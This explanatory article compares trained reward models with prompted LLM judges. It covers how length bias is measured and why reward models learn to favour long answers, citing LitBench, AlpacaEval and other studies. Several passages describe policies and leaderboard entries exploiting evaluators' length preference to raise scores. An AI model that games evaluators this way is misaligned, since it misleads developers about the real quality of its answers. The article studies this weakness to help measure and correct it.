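# Trained reward models and prompted LLM judges: how their length and content biases differ

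## What is the difference between a reward model and a prompted judge?

Reward models and prompted judges are language models that grade the output of other language models. A reward model is trained to score answers using preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer that somebody preferred. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that gets its grading instructions in a prompt and has had no training for that task. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use both to train and evaluate chatbots. Researchers have found that both often favour long answers, though for different reasons, because they grade answers differently.

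Learned evaluators are needed for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. A short program can check whether a chatbot has given 6 as the square root of 36, but it cannot grade a travel blog post about Hawaii. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) includes that writing task in MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots. Two good posts may share hardly a sentence. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, so they could give a good post a low score because it differs from the reference. People can grade the posts, but slowly and at some expense, so learned evaluators are used in their place.

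### How a reward model arrives at a score

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. A final layer normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. In the usual conversion, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. This produces one number, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The layer uses the last token because the model reads from left to right, so only that token's hidden state covers the whole prompt and the whole answer.

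At first that number means nothing. To give it meaning, developers need a rule that connects scores to preferences, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

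The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the scores imply about a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. Equal scores would imply 50%, and a difference of 3.0 about 95%.

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

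$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

If the labeller chose the answer with the score of 2.0, the loss for the pair is 0.31 and the weights change only slightly. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31 and the push to change the score difference is nearly three times as strong. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a margin of 3.0 has a loss of 0.05 and barely changes the weights.

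The formula contains no term for accuracy or helpfulness, so a developer's idea of a good answer gets into the reward model only through the labels. The model learns whatever features of the text best separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports that most developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta added a margin for strongly preferred answers in Llama 2 and removed it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

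Some reward models are built and trained differently. A few have several outputs, one for each attribute such as helpfulness, and learn from ratings of individual answers. Others predict whether a mathematical solution is correct, token by token or step by step. From here on, "reward model" means one that gives a single score, unless stated otherwise.

### Why a score means little by itself

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 fit the labels exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. Adding any constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training on preferences without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma. *From Approximation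 to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a one-line proof and describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". A score of 2.0 therefore can't be judged good or bad without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The missing zero point is harmless in the two most common uses of a reward model. In best-of-n, a model generates n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the evaluator scores highest. The constant cannot change which answer that is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that stops the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. A second lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*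 shows that the constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Comparing scores across prompts can cause problems, for example when someone wants to keep the best 30% of a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four answers each, all rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 by human annotators. When six reward models each selected the top 30% of all the answers, the selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each answer's score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order of answers within any prompt, but selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

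So the baselines did carry information, since they were generally higher for prompts that had drawn better answers. This would be expected of the three models, out of six, that were trained on ratings. But the largest fall was in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss allows useful baselines but doesn't guarantee them. Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare, because their ranges can differ widely. For this reason, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) converted scores to ranks before comparing one model's preferences with another's in *RewardBench 2*, a study built around a benchmark for reward models.

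### How a prompted judge arrives at a verdict

A prompted judge is a language model used without an added layer or further training. The developer writes a prompt containing an instruction to act as a judge, a list of criteria, the user's question, and one or two answers. The model then generates text in the ordinary way, usually a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, and a program extracts the verdict.

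The prompts that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench are still a common reference point. In their prompt for comparing two answers, they told the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, including "level of detail". They also told it, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." To follow both instructions, a judge has to reward detail without rewarding the extra words it takes, and the prompt has no guidance on how to do this. Their prompt for grading a single answer from 1 to 10 has the same criteria but no instruction about length.

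Those two prompts correspond to the two basic formats. In pairwise judging, the evaluator sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and rates it. A prompted judge can do either. A standard reward model is trained on pairs but used pointwise. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for evaluators, describes such a model as scoring each answer independently and selecting the one with the higher score.

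Comparing ten chatbots on one question takes ten pointwise scores but 45 pairwise comparisons. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed the two similar answers to several judges, and then swapped them. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%, mostly because it kept choosing whichever answer came first. These models are from 2023, and the test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. The remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agreed. A pointwise reward model cannot have this problem because it scores one answer at a time.

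Pointwise ratings from a prompted judge tend to be coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked general-purpose models to rate four answers separately from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of them the same rating. A reward model's scores have decimals and almost never tie. One way around this is to average many sampled ratings, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did with ten ratings per answer from two Claude models.

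A prompted judge usually explains its verdict in writing, but it doesn't have to. *JudgeBench* includes one judge that only names its preferred answer and another that writes its own answer to the question, then analyses the two candidates before giving a verdict. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

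### Generative reward models, and what separates the three kinds

A generative reward model is trained to judge, like a standard reward model, but it writes its verdict as text, like a prompted judge, often after writing out its reasoning. Early examples in *FairJudge*'s (2026) survey of related work include JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J. Another, Prometheus, takes a scoring rubric along with the answer, so its user can still change the criteria.

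Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) divides the field into "discriminative judges", which output a score, and "generative judges", which output text, whether or not they were trained to judge. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as the same thing. Separating trained from untrained judges is useful for studying bias, because a trained judge's bias may come from its training examples.

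| | Reward model | Generative reward model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | Preference labels | Training in judging, sometimes with a rubric in the prompt | The prompt, as a general-purpose model interprets it |
| Answers seen at a time | One | One or two | Usually one or two |
| Output | A number | Text | Text |
| How to change the criteria | New data or further training | Further training, or a new rubric where the model accepts one | A new prompt |

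A prompted judge applies learned preferences as well as the criteria stated in its prompt. General-purpose chat models have usually been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zheng and colleagues gave as a reason to expect their judgments to match human ones. This training can leave the judge with preferences of its own, some of which may have come from a reward model. Someone who dislikes the judge's verdicts can quickly rewrite the prompt and run it again, though the judge may not follow the new wording. A standard reward model has no comparable place for grading instructions, so its owner has to change the training or correct the scores afterwards.

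The purpose of the evaluation doesn't separate reward models from prompted judges either. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics, which include prompted judges. Both estimate the quality of generated text. Developers use the estimates from reward models to improve a model, and those from metrics to find out where it needs improving. He also found that the two research communities rarely cite each other, with citations between them making up less than 10% of the total.

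In practice, developers often also use reward models to filter datasets and rank finished answers, and prompted judges to produce training signals. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two preference datasets, one of which consists of 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o acting as a judge. A reward model trained on such data learns to predict a prompted judge's verdicts, so it can pick up the judge's biases as well as its accurate judgments.

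## What counts as a length bias, and how is it measured?

An evaluator has a length bias if its verdict changes with an answer's length while the answer's quality stays the same. The main difficulty is holding quality constant, because longer answers are often better. They can cover more cases, give examples and explain steps that a short answer skips. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including the Hawaii blog post from MT-Bench. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer one, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large. The researchers didn't call this a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

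Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. A judge makes a judgment error when it misjudges quality, for example by preferring an answer that gives 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake. It shows a judgment bias when its verdict changes with a feature irrelevant to the task, even though the quality of the answers stays the same. A weak judge might pick a long wrong answer over a short correct one for either reason, so counting wrong verdicts isn't enough to establish a length bias.

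### What would an unbiased evaluator do?

The simplest standard is that scores should be uncorrelated with length across a whole dataset. This is easy to test but a poor target. If the longer answers in a dataset are better on average, an evaluator that judged quality perfectly would give them higher scores, and one whose scores were uncorrelated with length would have to be penalising length.

A stricter standard is that length should not affect the score when quality is fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adopt a version of this for reward models, in which length should not change the reward if the answer's correctness stays the same. They tested this on grade-school maths problems because a solution can triple in length and still be correct. The standard is much harder to apply to a travel post, because tripling its length would also make it better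 or worse.

The third standard is agreement with people. Saito and colleagues argue that a judge that replaces human labellers only has to reproduce their choices, including their preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares evaluators with the human preference rate rather than with 50%. The weakness of this standard is that people's preference for length may itself be a flaw. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model evaluators on multilingual answers, found that both slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more than the models. Those models have no excess preference for length by the human standard, but they could still favour the longer of two equally good answers.

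The choice of standard had practical consequences for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's developers originally didn't control for length because people had shown similar biases on the data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that human voters probably wouldn't have rewarded.

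### Does extra information count as quality?

Part of the disagreement is about what "quality" includes. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's appeal to an evaluator into two parts. Desirability, D, is the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, and not on length. Information mass, H, is the amount of information in the answer, and it generally grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much an answer contains that the instruction doesn't already determine. For an answer z to an instruction x, they assume that

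$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

One study tested whether GPT-4, used as a judge, favors long answers for their length or for what the extra words add. The baseline was GPT-4's ordinary answers, so an ordinary answer had a win rate of 50% by definition. Pasting the same answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked for detail won about 66% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while concise ones won 16%. So GPT-4 was mostly rewarding what the extra words added rather than the word count.

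These results show that both parts affect the win rate, but not that they add up as the formula assumes. More information also doesn't always make an answer better. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a shorter one. The longer answer contained more information, but nobody needed it for a yes-or-no question. An evaluator can therefore have no length preference between equally informative answers and still overvalue information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of answers about images still strongly preferred the more informative answer, even when it was wrong, after the answers had been made equally long.

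### Correlation over all prompts, and within each prompt

The most common measure is the correlation between length and score over all answers to all prompts. With ℓ for length and r for score, the pooled correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)\,\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

This mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. The scores in the following example are invented.

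| Prompt | Shorter answer | Score | Longer answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a word | 50 words | 1.0 | 100 words | 0.5 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 200 words | 3.0 | 300 words | 2.5 |
| Write a travel post | 500 words | 5.0 | 700 words | 4.5 |

The evaluator prefers the shorter answer to every prompt. Yet the pooled correlation between length and score over the six answers is +0.89, because the prompts that call for long answers also happen to have high scores. Those differences in score between prompts may be meaningless, since the zero point of a reward model's scores can shift from prompt to prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its two answers changes the pooled correlation to −0.26 without changing any preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a regression-based measure of how much a reward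 depends on a feature also changes when a different constant is added to each prompt's scores.

Real reward models show similar gaps. In *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, the pooled correlation was +0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, but the longest answer won on only 30.8% of prompts. Chance would give 20%, so the preference for the longest answer was real but weak. Fein and colleagues report a starker case for one of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. Its pooled rank correlation was +0.37 on RewardBench 2, yet in the maths test the model chose a correct answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and only 56% of the time when the correct answer was verbose.

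The obvious repair is to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average over the N prompts:

$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathrm{corr}_{y}\big(\ell(y),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

The constants cancel when the correlation is calculated within each prompt, and in the invented example the result is −1. The within-prompt correlation is also more relevant to best-of-n, where the evaluator chooses only among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues calculated it from 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They found that a published correction method had reduced the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation had risen slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, so checking only the pooled figure would have made the method look successful.

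Within-prompt correlation still doesn't separate length from quality. If the longer answers to a prompt are better, a fair evaluator's scores should correlate positively with length, and a correlation of zero may hide a penalty on length. Opposite preferences on different prompts can also cancel in the average. This is a realistic concern because Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length had a different shape on each of their three prompts. Correlation also measures only how closely scores follow length, not how many points they change with an extra hundred words.

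### Accuracy when the better answer is longer

If each pair of answers has a label for the better one, quality can enter the measure directly. Zou and colleagues divide the pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter, and subtract the evaluator's accuracies:

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better is shorter}}$$

A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 percentage points (100% − 0%), and one that always picks the shorter answer scores −100. A judge that is equally accurate on both groups scores zero, even if it picks at random, so the difference should always be read together with the two accuracies. Saito and colleagues had earlier built a similar measure from a criterion in fairness research, which requires a classifier to be equally accurate for different groups of people. They applied the criterion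 to longer and shorter answers instead.

Both measures treat the human labels as correct, so neither detects length bias in the labels themselves. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. If a short answer is better only because the long one contains a subtle mistake, low accuracy on such pairs may come from failure to spot the mistake rather than from length bias.

Fein and colleagues avoid both problems with a controlled comparison. For each maths problem they took one wrong answer and one correct answer, averaging 184 and 171 words, and had a model rewrite the correct one at an average of 477 words. The evaluator then compared the wrong answer with each version of the correct one. Since the problem, the wrong answer and the correctness of the other answer stay the same, a gap in accuracy between the concise and verbose versions is much better evidence of a length bias. It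 would be reasonable to lower the score a little for spending 477 words on a simple sum, but not to prefer a wrong answer. The test needs questions with checkable answers, so it can't be used on open-ended ones.

### Counterfactual pairs, and how to correct the rewriting

For open-ended questions, researchers usually rewrite one answer so that only its length changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for 100 queries per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Let Δᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature, here the longer one, minus the score of the other version. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the longer version:

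$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$$

The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority, where hᵢ is 1 if most people preferred the longer version and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

An evaluator can have the same skew rate as people and still disagree with them on every pair. Suppose people prefer the longer version in the first 50 of 100 pairs, and the evaluator prefers it in the other 50. Both have a skew rate of 50%. The skew rate also counts a score difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 5. With 100 pairs, a skew rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest bias.

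Zhou and colleagues use a variant that tries to keep judgment errors out. They take pairs with a known better answer, rewrite them so that the bias favours the worse answer, and look only at the verdicts that were correct beforehand. Their bias sensitivity rate is the share of these that become wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{correct before, wrong after}}{\text{correct before}}$$

This measure excludes cases the judge originally got wrong, but it also ignores verdicts that change from wrong to correct. A judge close to indifferent between two answers may change its verdict after any rewriting. Zhou and colleagues tested one strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on nine kinds of bias and counted 288 verdicts that became wrong and 243 that became correct. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the model's 11.4% rate on this measure can't all be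 attributed to bias.

All these tests depend on the rewriting. Language models rarely change just one thing when they rewrite a text. They correct typos and tidy the formatting without being asked, and the evaluator may react to that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. Starting from a short answer, a model first lengthens it and then shortens the result again. The effect of length is the score of the lengthened version minus the score of the version that was lengthened and shortened:

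$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Long}(y)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Short}(\text{Long}(y))\big)$$

If an answer starts out short, a rewriting model lengthens it and then shortens it again. If it starts out long, the model shortens it first and then lengthens it. In both cases, δ is the longer rewrite's score minus the shorter rewrite's score, and the average δ over many answers is the estimated effect of length on the score. The comparison leaves out the original answer, so both versions have been through the rewriter and had their typos fixed.

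Reber and colleagues tested the procedure on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review had a score of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, so measuring the effect from this rewrite alone would wrongly show that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. When they applied the method to several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than the differences between the average scores of long and short answers.

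The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on the feature under test. The first condition is doubtful for length. A model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the estimate can include the value of the information. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for length, the short version lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds a recommended duration and the name of a stress hormone. A rewriter should therefore get explicit instructions to add words but no content, and somebody should check that it followed them.

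### Length-controlled win rates

The last method corrects a benchmark's results for the judge's preference. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the chance that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

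Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each model. The middle term is the effect of length, and its tanh makes each extra word matter less as the length gap grows. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging the predicted chances of winning over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

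The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Without it, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. With it, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length.

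The regression can also give a wrong result for a model whose answers are all long, because it can't separate the effect of length from the model's strength. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If extra length adds useful information, removing the length term removes some real quality along with the bias.

Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates are far from human votes. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline in 10.8% of cases, while the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. This comparison isn't quite fair because people were voting on answers of unequal length, while the correction estimates the win rate at equal length. Hu and colleagues also had people compare the same answers with baseline answers of similar length, which is closer to the question Dubois and colleagues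 asked. The human figure was then 29.6%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 6. For answers written to be both detailed and relevant, it shrinks from 17 points to 10, which is still a large error. Simply matching the lengths before judging worked better, bringing GPT-4's win rates within about 1 point of the human ones.

### Which measure can show that an evaluator ignores length?

An evaluator ignores length if its verdict stays the same when only the length changes. Neither kind of correlation can show this, because neither holds quality fixed, and a length-controlled win rate describes the model being evaluated, not the judge. The best evidence comes from counterfactual pairs with the same content at different lengths, with the rewriting errors cancelled. The score differences within these pairs should be small compared with those between good and bad answers, both on individual prompts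 and on average. A skew rate of 50% isn't enough, since an evaluator could strongly favour long answers on half the prompts and short ones on the rest. Where answers are checkable, the evaluator should also be about equally accurate whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

Even then, the result holds only for answers like the ones tested. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can remove a reward's dependence on length in the test data, but that some of this dependence can remain in the answers a policy writes after training on that reward. Someone who plans to train on a reward model therefore has to repeat the test on the trained policy's answers.

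## Why does a reward model learn to favour long answers?

A reward model learns to favour long answers mainly because the longer answer wins more often in its training data. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to use any feature that helps predict the labeller's choice, and length is one of the easiest to detect. Training can also amplify the preference, so a modest imbalance in the labels can produce a reward model that picks the longer answer considerably more often than the labellers did.

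### From an imbalance to a weight

The effect is easiest to see in a toy reward model that knows only which of two answers is longer. It gives the longer answer w points and the shorter one none. Let p be the share of training pairs in which the labeller chose the longer answer. In those pairs the chosen answer leads by w, and in the others it trails by w, so the average loss is

$$L(w) = -p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)$$

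The slope of this curve is σ(w) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(w) = p. Solving for w gives

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of short stories from Reddit and found that the preferred story was longer in 65.25% of them. This gives a length weight of w = ln(0.6525/0.3475), or about 0.63. If the preferred story were longer in 50% of pairs, the weight would be zero, and at 40% it would be −0.41. So the loss has no built-in bias towards length, and the sign of the weight depends on the data.

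A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't compare the lengths of two answers, but it can learn a weight w that it adds to the score for each word. At w = 0, the slope of the loss is minus half the average of (chosen length − rejected length). Training therefore raises w whenever the chosen answers are longer on average, even if the longer answer wins only half the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer is 300 words longer in one pair and 20 words shorter in another. The longer answer wins one of the two pairs, but the learned weight is still positive.

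Two equally long answers have no effect on the weight on length, because the length term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise argues that a reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them can come only from pairs that contain one of each. Few pairs do, but nearly all contain answers of different lengths, so nearly every label carries some information about length.

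The toy model leaves out every feature of an answer except length. Suppose longer answers win only because they are better. A reward model that could measure quality perfectly would then give length zero weight. If it can measure quality in only some pairs, length helps it predict the rest and keeps a positive weight. The labels can't show which features the labellers cared about. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same preferences, so an irrelevant feature can look the same as a relevant one, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix this.

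### How unbalanced are real preference data?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer wins in three datasets, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for test pairs from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) dialogues. The last column gives the result of the formula above for these counts.

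| Preference data | Source of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Weight if length were the only feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| HH (chatbot dialogues) | Human annotators | 58% | 0.32 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCD (chatbot dialogues) | Prompts for good and bad answers | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| LitBench stories, before balancing | Reddit upvotes | 65.25% | 0.63 |

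Preferred answers tend to be longer across very different kinds of label. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for helpful output and the other under a prompt for unhelpful output, and nobody chose between them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in four other collections, and the preferred ones were longer by between 23 and 86 words on average. The largest gap was in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge. In a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, where users voted, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160.

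### What happened when LitBench left the imbalance in

Fein, Russo and colleagues tested the effect of the training data directly. They took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They paired two stories only if their votes differed by at least 25% and the one with more votes was posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer.

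At this point the longer story won 65.25% of pairs. To remove the imbalance, they sorted the pairs into 100 bins by length difference and deleted pairs until stories that were longer by a given amount won as often as stories that were shorter by that amount. This is stricter than getting the longer story's overall share of wins to 50%, and it also brings the average length difference close to zero. They were left with 43,827 training pairs and a separate test set of 2,480 pairs from later posts.

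They then trained reward models on this set and on two larger, less selective ones, starting each time from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. One of the larger sets had 1.03 million pairs and followed the rule about posting time, but wasn't balanced for length. The reward model trained on it levelled off at about 70% accuracy on the balanced test and in most cases strongly preferred the longer story. The other set had 395,000 pairs and ignored posting time, and the model trained on it levelled off at 65%. The balanced training set gave higher accuracy than either, with less than a twentieth as many pairs as the largest set. The study's best reward model reached 78%, but it has 8 billion parameters, so the gap between 70% and 78% doesn't measure the effect of balancing.

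Always choosing the longer story would score only about 50% on the balanced test, so the reward model that reached 70% must also have learned something about what makes a story good. But it probably made more errors on pairs where the shorter story had won. The study doesn't give the exact share of pairs in which the model picked the longer story. If that share was also 70%, the model was right in 90% of the pairs where the longer story had won and in only 50% of those where the shorter one had.

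This wasn't a clean test of length balancing, because the sets differed in other ways. The researchers describe the set of 1.03 million pairs as unfiltered apart from the pairing rules, so it included stories with very few votes. Their labels are noisier, which could explain part of the lower accuracy. The set could also include very short stories, so its imbalance may not have been 65.25%. A cleaner experiment would randomly delete filtered pairs until 43,827 were left and compare the result with the balanced set. The lack of length balancing is still the most likely reason for the strong preference for longer stories, since noise in the votes wouldn't favour either length.

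The experiment also doesn't show that Reddit's readers were wrong to favour longer stories, because balancing removes the imbalance whatever its cause. A longer story has more room for characters and a twist, and some readers may simply enjoy the length.

### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

Some of the growth in length bias comes from turning scores into choices. In the data, the longer story wins 65% of the labels, and the toy model correctly gives it a 65% chance of winning. But anyone who uses the model to pick a winner will take the story with the higher score, which is the longer one every time, even though the fitted weight is correct.

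Other features weaken this effect in real reward models. Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the HH dialogues, where the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs. One model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, was right in 80.7% of the pairs where the longer answer was preferred and in 56.9% of those where the shorter one was, which implies that it chose the longer answer in about 65% of all pairs. For a second model, built on Gemma2-9B, the accuracies were 80.9% and 47.6%, which implies about 69%. The fitted curve of reward against length rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes falling slightly, so neither model gave a fixed bonus per word.

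Length is also easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues recorded the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. When the models scored one answer much higher than the other, it was usually the longer one, and overwhelmingly so when they picked the wrong answer. A fairly small group of easy pairs may therefore have taught the models to rely on length.

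Balancing a dataset by length doesn't always stop a reward model from favouring long answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by length difference, the within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. One possible reason is that something that usually comes with length, such as detail, still separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Balancing also lowered accuracy on all three datasets. On WebGPT it fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model learned very little from the balanced data.

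An experiment on formatting shows that a few hundred examples can be enough to bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset of about 71,600 pairs, deleted every example containing a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer that differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added roughly 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the dataset, in which the version with a list always won. The preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

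The added pairs were a tiny part of the data, but only they carried information about lists, and their labels all agreed. In the toy model this means p = 1, where the formula gives no finite weight and the weight keeps growing as long as training continues. Almost every pair carries information about length, but those labels conflict. A reward model could still learn a strong length preference for a rare kind of prompt if the few examples of it all favoured the longer answer.

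Training a policy on the reward can further amplify the preference, because adding words is an easy way to raise the score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that agreed with one another on ordinary test data often disagreed about the answers a policy wrote after training, because those answers had moved away from the reward models' training data. The effect on length depended on the task. Summarisation models tuned for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, while those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

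### The gap between human and reward-model choices

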